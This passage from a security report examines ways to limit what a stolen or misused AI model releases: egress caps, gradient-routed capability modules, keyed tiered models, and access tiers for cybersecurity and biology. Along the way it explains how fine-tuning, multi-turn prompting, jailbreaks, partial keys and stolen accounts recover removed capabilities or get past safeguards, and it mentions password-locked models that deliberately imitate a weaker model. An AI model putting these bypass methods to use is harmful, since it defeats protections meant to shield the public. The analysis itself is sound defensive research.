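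Thiergart and colleagues designed the enclaves mainly for a laboratory whose models do much of its research. They expect such models to become more valuable for internal work than for answering customers. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all take place inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code can run. The enclaves sit within a larger network for other research, which also has no connection to the outside world. A thief who got weights past the cap would therefore still need a way to get them out of the laboratory's network.

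Hardware enforces the cap. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each organisation, which should base it on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. To stay under the cap, they suggest removing the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes before its final answer) and sending out only the results. A model inside the enclave could also send out a short plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft requires other controls where they aren't. Rinberg's estimate suggests that a large public text service may already not meet that condition.

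Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft in June 2026, when it had 43 controls in ten families. The SL5 Task Force's section on outbound limits, *Prevent Exfiltration*, kept its March wording.

### The cost for training across sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, and the cap makes this very difficult. Usually, each site works on different data, and the sites exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. There is one change per weight, so at one byte each, the exchange for a trillion-weight model is a terabyte, as large as the model itself. Through a 1 MB/s cap, the exchange would take 11.6 days for each step.

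Some training methods need fewer exchanges between sites. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes one, DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone and the sites synchronise only every 100 steps or so. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, but 100 steps would still take 11.6 days. Compressing the exchanges would shorten this, but a thief could also use compression to get the model out faster. A connection fast enough to keep two copies of a model synchronised is usually fast enough for a thief to steal the model.

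Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under their rules. They mention one speculative alternative, having couriers carry each day's changes between sites on encrypted drives. With one exchange a day and 100 steps between exchanges, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, so each site would have to train for many more steps between exchanges. The draft leaves open whether a developer could instead secure a fast long-distance link against a nation-state.

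Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes bandwidth limits that let a data centre run models but not train new ones, and estimates that training under them would be at least 350 times less efficient. Weight enclaves would probably reduce training efficiency by less, because Lucid's limits apply between small groups of chips, while the SL5 draft lets chips inside an enclave communicate at full speed. A developer that can fit its whole training run into one site loses much less efficiency, but it then depends on that site.

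### What gets past a limit

A network cap doesn't stop an insider from carrying data out on a storage drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues left such insiders out of their analysis. Against this threat, the SL5 draft relies on guarded rooms with at least two authorised people present at all times. The encrypted drives that carry large transfers between enclaves also bypass the cap by design, so their security depends on the couriers and the keys.

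A cap on transfer speed does not protect anything small. At 100 kB/s, an attacker can copy out a 32-byte encryption key in under a millisecond, and a 100-megabyte add-on that gives a model a special skill in 17 minutes. A cap also can't protect research methods that people carry in their heads, because those don't cross the network.

The cap also has to let ordinary answers through, including those a rival collects for distillation. Rinberg makes a similar point about dangerous requests. Compressing an answer allows a tighter cap, but the user still receives the answer.

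## Separating capabilities inside one model

In an ordinary model, the same weights help with poetry, tax law and virology. If a developer could keep the dangerous abilities in separate weights, it could leave those weights out of most copies of the model. Stealing one of those copies would then release less capability.

### Why later training leaves the capability in place

Developers usually restrict a model after its main training. They fine-tune it to refuse certain requests, or run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't have to run the classifiers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trace the problem to the main training, which gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately. Later training mostly changes which of those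 abilities the model shows.

Unlearning is a more direct attempt at removal, in which the developer adjusts a trained model's weights until it does badly on a chosen subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a test in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject restored most of the hazardous ability. The testers concluded that unlearning mainly hides knowledge rather than deleting it.

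An attacker may not need the weights to recover unlearned knowledge. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), knowledge that seemed gone when testers asked single questions often came back when they asked the model to correct itself or led up to the question in conversation. Stronger unlearning helped, but it made the model's behaviour more rigid and still did not remove the knowledge. For a developer estimating *R(c)*, it seems safest to assume that a stolen model releases as much with unlearning as without it.

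### Training without the dangerous data

Teaching a model an ability it never learned is harder than restoring one that was suppressed after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. Another version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, and this filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand.

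Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, and it did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing to about a thirtieth.

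But fine-tuning can restore knowledge that filtering kept out of a model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable text could restore the missing biology knowledge in one of O'Brien's models for less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on those proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. Anyone able to steal a leading model could afford that, so filtering mostly protects against thieves who lack the right data or the skill to use it.

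Filtering also takes the ability away from everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. To serve them as well, a developer has to train a second model, and offering every combination of four optional subjects would require sixteen. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) treats such a set of separately trained models as the "gold standard" for access control, but far too expensive for leading models. Separate models also limit what a thief gains from stealing one of them, because the weights of the model without virology contain nothing learned from the virology data.

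### Choosing which weights learn from which data

A cheaper approach is to train one model on everything but control where it stores what it learns. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software calculates corrections to the weights, called gradients, that would reduce the error. Nearly every document changes nearly every weight, so abilities become mixed together.

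*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking some of the corrections made to a network during training. The developer labels the data and decides which part of the network each kind of data may change. After training, the developer can ablate (switch off or delete) the part that learned the unwanted subject.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent the corrections for a single word, "California", to one chosen position in the model's internal signal. After training, that position had also become associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and Los Angeles, although they had not routed any of those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network starts to specialise in a subject, it also picks up related material that nobody has labelled. This could make routing more tolerant of incomplete labelling than filtering, since a filter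 does nothing about the documents it misses.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) improved the method and tested how hard the removal is to reverse. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, routed what it learned from biology text into a small set of weights, and then deleted that set. An attacker had to fine-tune the resulting model on 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and only 13 million for a model with conventional unlearning. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

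### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, extended this idea to several removable abilities at once with a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons that does much of the work of storing knowledge. GRAM keeps this block as the core and puts several small blocks next to it, one for each specialist subject. The small blocks for one subject, taken across all layers, form a module. With four subjects, the output *y* of the blocks in one layer is:

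*y* = *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*x*)

Here *x* is the signal entering the blocks, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the small blocks. Each *m* is a switch, set to 1 if its small block is on and 0 if it is off. The core has no switch because it always runs.

The model trains on small batches of text, and the label on each batch determines what runs and what changes. In the main test, the settings were:

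| Batch | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core in half of batches |

The other specialist subjects follow the same rule as virology. Running a random module on some general text trains the core to work with modules switched on or off. Letting virology change the core half the time improves the model overall, but some of the virology ends up in weights that the developer can't remove.

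After training, the developer chooses a set of abilities by setting the switches. Four switches give sixteen combinations from a single training run. Roland and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1 and found that the specialist ability rose smoothly while general ability stayed the same.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues score each model by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they convert it into training time. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. If *s*(*loss*) is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss on a subject, then:

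compute ratio = *s*(loss of the tested model) / *s*(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal model would score at least 1 on the subjects it keeps and 0 on those it has lost.

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had modules, including alien encounters and races against a deadline, and the rest were the core. The model was tiny, with about 26 million weights. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately trained filtered models, with an unlearning method, and with adapters, small add-ons that they trained afterwards on top of a frozen general model. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on the removed topics to see how much came back.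 These are the average compute ratios:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while fine-tuning nearly undid the unlearning. A ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic is consistent with successful removal, because the filtered models had never seen the topic and scored about the same. The ratio stays this high because most of a children's story about aliens is ordinary English, which a model can learn from the other stories.

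The models' writing shows the difference better than the ratios do. Roland and colleagues gave them the start of a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the boy finds a small, glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The story is still coherent, but it misses the point of the topic.

The separation also held when Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics from four to twenty. The ratio stayed at about 0.9 for kept topics and was between 0.65 and 0.74 for removed topics. After fine-tuning, the ratio for removed topics rose to between 0.71 and 0.84.

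### Four specialist subjects

The main test used more realistic data and a model with 800 million weights. The core learned from 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and each module had 49.2 million weights.

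GRAM again came close to the filtered models on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed, using one training run where filtering needed five. With the virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. Turning a module off mainly increased errors on specialist words such as "viral" and "fission", and barely affected ordinary words in the same sentences.

Adapters did about as well as GRAM here, and they are an established technique that is simpler to add to an existing process. But when Roland and colleagues switched on all four at once, the adapters interfered with one another and lowered the scores on every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though the model had never trained with all of them on. The researchers can't yet explain why.

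GRAM had a clearer advantage when half of the training data had no labels. A filter has to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learns it. GRAM trains the core and every module on unlabelled text. In this test, on models with 400 million weights, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

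This probably happened because the virology module had already begun to specialise and so absorbed much of the unlabelled virology too. The result may be the most useful one for a real developer, because nobody can reliably label every document in a collection the size of the web. However, Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules from 10% of the size of the ordinary block to about 1% to get good performance.

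### Larger models and a small attacker

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models at every size. They suggest that small models learn mostly general language from any text, and the core can supply that, while large models learn more that is specific to the subject. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend with medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues saw it with viral proteins.

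The trend is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights also did not fit the pattern of the other results. They attribute this to a change in how they combined corrections from different batches, which made one of their other settings too strong.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but partly because of how the test worked. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens on each removed subject. That was roughly a fifth of the original training data on the subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker would not necessarily have proportionally less data for a larger model.

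O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of a removed ability, even from a filtered model. GRAM has at best matched filtering on fully labelled data, so the estimate of under $100 for one of O'Brien's models is a useful warning for GRAM too. A thief who steals the core without its virology module may be able to train a replacement if they can collect enough virology papers.

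### Where the separation could fail

Some abilities may be too entangled to separate. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a weapon, and a model good at fixing software is probably also good at finding flaws in it. If an ability depends on general skill, removing a module either leaves much of the ability in the core or damages something that ordinary users need. Roland and colleagues accept that this entanglement could defeat any method of this kind.

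They also labelled whole datasets, so any virology on an ordinary web page counted as general text and may have left some specialist knowledge in the core. The comparison with filtering is fair because the filtered models were trained on the same pages, but neither model lacked all knowledge of the subject.

It is unclear how well a change in loss measures a change in danger. Loss averages over every word, while an attacker may need only one fact or procedure. Averages can also hide uneven removal. In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested, filtering clearly reduced its ability to predict mutation effects in only one family of viruses, and barely changed that ability for some others. Rathi and Radford's exam results suggest that a large enough rise in loss removes practical ability, but Roland and colleagues did not run such tests on their modules.

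O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. A core without its virology module would probably have the same weakness, and the better its general reasoning, the more it could do with a virology textbook in its prompt.

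These experiments also differ from a product in model size and training. The largest model had 5 billion weights, while the trillion-weight model in the egress example would be 200 times larger. Roland and colleagues tested the models straight after their main training. Developers then teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, which changes the weights again, and nobody knows whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation.

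A related method divides knowledge much more finely. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, and assigned each article 100 random neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. This could help a publisher that wants an article removed, but it is less suitable for limiting what a thief gets. Each neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so a developer couldn't easily give one article's neurons to a separate custodian.

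### A secret key that rearranges the weights

GRAM's developer protects an ability by withholding some weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose publishing all the weights and withholding only the order in which to arrange them. They call the result a Tiered Language Model.

The idea grew out of password-locked models, which relied on a secret phrase in the prompt. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained models to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing. El Feghali and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights could restore the locked ability by training the model on a few demonstrations. This was possible because the password was only a cue that the model had learned to respond to.

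In a Tiered Language Model, the key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two neurons from different layers, or two attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) from different layers. The swaps involve about 5% of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues built two models, and the key for the smaller one had 880 swaps. The published model works normally without the key, and applying the key rearranges its weights to make a second model with extra abilities.

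Shuffling an ordinary model this way simply damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to 5% of Qwen3-8B, an existing open model, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore have to train for both arrangements from the start, in two stages:

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable 5% changes only when the key is in use, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%.
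2. The developer freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data with the key applied. A penalty discourages any change in what the public arrangement predicts.

Training both arrangements at every step would double the computation, but using the key at only one step in twenty reduced the extra computation to about 5% with little drop in quality. The public version also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

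El Feghali and colleagues tested models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They trained the larger one on 4 billion tokens of Spanish with the key applied. Its Spanish improved steadily with the key and not at all without it, while its English stayed stable either way. In a separate test, they taught it to follow instructions. On a benchmark where another model judges the answers, its win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key and fell to about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised the age, job, hobby and salary of 400 invented people, and recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

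Another version of the smaller model had three keys, each controlling a different 5% of the weights. The first key unlocked German, the second added Turkish when used with the first, and all three unlocked Spanish as well. Training each new language left the earlier ones intact. A leak of the first key would release only German. But a user cleared for the highest tier has to hold all three keys, so one careless user at that level could release all three languages.

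### How the key fails

El Feghali and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with part of a key by applying random selections of the correct swaps. They tried 100 selections of each size on the model that had memorised the 400 people. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply, so an attacker with 85% of the key did hardly better than one with 5%.

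A single key therefore produces threshold loss, much like secret sharing, but without the mathematical guarantee. El Feghali and colleagues showed only that random parts of the key failed to unlock the model. They did not test an attacker who searches systematically for the missing swaps.

The published weights also contain a clue, because the swapped neurons tend to have smaller weights than the others after the private training. A simple test based on size identified the swapped parts with a score of 0.54, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The attacker would still have to work out which part swaps with which, and even a small model has an enormous number of possible pairings. But the clue narrows the search, and a more sophisticated attack might use it.

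In another test, the attacker had no key but knew the facts about half of the 400 invented people. Fine-tuning the public version on that half revealed no facts about the others, even after 100 passes through the data. A password lock would probably have failed this test. But invented salaries favour the defender, because nothing about one person helps anyone guess another's salary. An attacker who wants the model to know Spanish can train the public version on freely available Spanish text. The key therefore protects private facts better than it protects skills that the attacker could teach the model another way.

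### Stealing a module or a key

Neither team simulated a theft, so the consequences for a breach are an inference from the two designs. The most awkward is that separating an ability also makes it smaller and easier to steal. These are the sizes at two bytes per weight, and the times needed to get each item past an egress limit of 100 kB/s:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Key for a tiered model with 100 billion weights | 266 KiB | 3 seconds |
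| One GRAM module from the 800-million-weight model | 98 MB | 16 minutes |
| The core of that model | 1.6 GB | 4.4 hours |
| The core and all four modules | 2.0 GB | 5.5 hours |

El Feghali and colleagues calculated the key's size as a theoretical minimum and have not built a tiered model that large. They present the small size as an advantage because a developer can send a key to an authorised user more easily than an adapter of about 2 gigabytes. The small size also makes the key easier to steal. If the developer had instead kept all 100 billion weights secret, copying them at the same speed would take 23 days.

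A leaked key also can't be revoked, because the developer can't change the lock on weights that people have already downloaded. If a thousand authorised users hold the same key, an attacker can steal it from any of them. The design is therefore probably best suited to abilities whose release would be unwelcome but not catastrophic.

A stolen GRAM module is useless without the core it was trained with, so the developer has a second chance to stop the thief. That protection disappears if the core is public. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could publish a model with its dangerous modules removed, but a thief would then need only the 98 MB module.

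How much GRAM limits a breach depends mainly on where the modules are kept. The cheapest arrangement is one set of servers that holds the core and every module, and switches modules on or off for each user. This controls what customers can do, but an intruder who takes over such a server can switch on every module or copy everything. Stealing the whole set takes only about an hour longer than stealing the core alone, so this arrangement limits the intruder no more than an ordinary model would.

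A developer could instead put only the core on its public servers and keep the virology module at a smaller, better-guarded site. A breach of the public servers would then release the general model without the module. The guarded site would need its own copy of the core, so an intruder there would get both, but not the cybersecurity module if that was kept at a third site. This resembles the gradual design in the five-custodian example, except that the first breach would release much more than later ones, because every site holds the core. It would also lose some of GRAM's savings, since modules at separate sites can't share machines.

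Capabilities are harder to separate during training because the modules learn alongside the core. An ordinary checkpoint therefore contains every module, and a thief who copies the checkpoint gets the complete model.

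## Giving different users different access

Most developers run one model for all users, rather than keeping dangerous abilities in separate weights, and decide how much of the model's capability each account may use. An access tier is a class of users who get the same models under the same restrictions. If only a few accounts can use the most dangerous abilities, a thief who steals an account at random will probably get one that can't use them.

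In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both set up access tiers for cybersecurity because their models had become very good at finding flaws in software. A defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", the example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Since the request doesn't show the user's purpose, both companies also look at who is asking.

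### The working parts of a tier

Admission starts with an identity check. OpenAI checks the government ID of individual applicants, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images for Anthropic.

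The tier then determines which models the user gets and how strictly the developer filters them. Anthropic mostly varies the filters. Its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. OpenAI also varies the filters, and it trains separate "Cyber" models that ordinary accounts can't query.

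The two approaches differ in how much capability a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, would release. A jailbreak that completely defeated Fable's filters would give every public account the abilities of Mythos, while a jailbreak of OpenAI's public model would release only what that model can do. That may still include most of the capability that matters, since the first of the separate models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a version of the public GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to do some extra security work.

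Filters on cheaper models also matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with its safeguards on, scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity benchmark with them off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%.

Usage limits restrict how much a user can request, and some do this by capping spending. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a $1,000 cap would limit a thief to 25 million tokens, or roughly 19 million words. That would do little to hinder someone who wants a few working attacks.

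Logging lets the developer look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, but stores nothing for some exempt customers. Logs are probably least useful in the highest tiers, because a thief who writes attack code from a professional penetration tester's account is doing the same kind of work as the account's owner.

The developer can also withdraw access. OpenAI did this after a fault in its identity checks. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply, according to its support page. Many users go through the same check, so a single flaw in it can admit many people who should not have access.

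### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

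A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how it blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without talking to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that malicious users are most dangerous when they can steer the model directly. A customer can submit code that it owns for a scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack.

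In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Authorised mock attacks, writing attack code | Mock attacks on power grids, flight systems or bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
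| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The three tiers include the same models and differ only in their cybersecurity filters. A company that wants the Red Team tier for its own staff must show evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and of its testers' experience. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier. Anthropic said that month that Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

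### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026, and it was larger from the start. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it should admit people by objective criteria and automate the process as much as possible.

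By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the scheme, now part of a product range named Daybreak. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, mainly for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities and community banks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

Daybreak has two tiers above the standard one. Blue, for everyday defence, is open to individuals. Red, for advanced testing, is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users get fewer refusals on Astra and can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber. The most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

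Extra access is off by default in both companies' schemes for large organisations. An administrator must assign it to particular people or projects, and OpenAI's users must also switch it on for a request. This applies the principle of least privilege, since employees who don't do security work keep ordinary accounts.

### Biology tiers

The biology schemes are newer and narrower. Fable 5 blocked professional biology and drug-development questions at release, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with the weaker Opus models. Anthropic worked with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants by the time it announced its support for scientists. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

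OpenAI offers two kinds of access for biology research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the first, which lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work. The second is access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life scientists. The Decoder reported that only enterprise customers in the United States could apply for it at launch. They needed a research purpose with clear public benefit, controls against abuse, and a secure environment that admitted only approved users. Organisations with Business agreements can now apply too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

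Neither company treats trust in one subject as trust in the other. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers leave the biology safeguards in place at every level.

### What a thief gets from one account

People often steal AI accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found what appeared to be the login details of 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. Most of these would release almost no capability in the sense used here, because a thief could buy the same access with a subscription, although the theft could still expose the victim's private conversations.

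Stolen accounts in the higher tiers release more. If the filters work as intended, the gains are:

| Stolen account | What the thief could newly do | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | Almost nothing | High-risk cybersecurity and biology |
| Anthropic, Defense | Analyse malware and confirm flaws with Mythos 5.2 | Writing attack code, biology |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Also write attack code and tools | The most severe techniques, biology |
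| Anthropic, Specialized | Also work on the most severe techniques | Biology |
| OpenAI, Blue | Get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, all Cyber models |
| OpenAI, Red | Get fewer refusals from Astra, use GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, without the further approval |

Each tier includes the abilities of the one below it, so an attacker who compromises a top-tier account gets everything the scheme offers in that subject. The design goal is to limit how much capability the worst single breach can release. Tiers reduce the number of accounts that could cause that breach, but they don't reduce the capability it would release.

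The number of accounts can still be large. Project Glasswing could have about 200 members, and the Specialized tier allows each of them 25 users, which makes 5,000 accounts. If each account independently has a chance *p* of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of *n* accounts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5,000 accounts, that chance is 99% if *p* is one in a thousand and 39% if *p* is one in ten thousand. A cap on users per organisation helps much less if the number of organisations keeps growing.

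Both companies therefore try to make these accounts harder to steal and less useful if they are stolen. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key. The secret on the key can't leave the device, so a stolen password is useless without the key itself. Members who have lost every other way to sign in can use a recovery code, but they have to wait 48 hours to get back in, which also slows down a thief who has stolen the code.

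Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic will let users in its Defense tier keep API keys that expire within seven days. It already requires users in the two higher tiers to turn them off. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer.

These controls have gaps. Applicants to Anthropic's programme attest that they have many of the required protections, such as background checks, and an attestation can be wrong or out of date. A physical key doesn't stop an attacker who controls a computer where the key's owner has already signed in. An administrator's account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary user's, because its holder decides who gets the extra access.

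Access within a tier can also depend on the user's employer. OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer requests from a Blue user if their organisation has approval for Red. A breach of one Blue account can therefore release more capability than a breach of another.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Outsiders got into Project Glasswing on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since 7 April. Its source provided screenshots and a live demonstration to support the account.

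One member of the group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with a guess about where the model was. They based the guess on what an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed about Anthropic's past practices (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). They had also used other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

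Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. A week later, California's state cybersecurity centre published a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which put the number of people at three and relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked their access. The group therefore had the model for at least two weeks and at most about three. (The bulletin dates the preview to 14 April, but Reuters and Anthropic's own account support the earlier date.)

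The breach seems to have stayed within the supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems. No account suggests that the group obtained the weights, so revoking its access was enough to end its use of the model.

The boundary between contractors and the restricted model failed. Keeping a model at a location that outsiders can guess protects it less well than checking whether each user has permission. Under least privilege, the contractor would have had access only to what the job needed, which probably would not have included several unreleased models.

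The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cybersecurity and so may have done no harm, but the capability released depends on what the group could have done. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. The incident doesn't prove that, but a developer estimating *R(c)* would be unwise to assume that only hobbyists tried to get access.

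### Opening a model in stages

Staged release applies the same idea over time. A developer opens a model first to its own staff, then to selected testers, then to vetted customers and finally to the public. If something goes wrong at an early stage, fewer people have access and the developer can still withhold the model from later groups.

Each stage reveals different problems. During Project Glasswing, Mythos found flaws faster than people could repair them, and Anthropic reported in June that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them. The unauthorised use exposed a weakness in supplier access while only about 50 organisations had official access.

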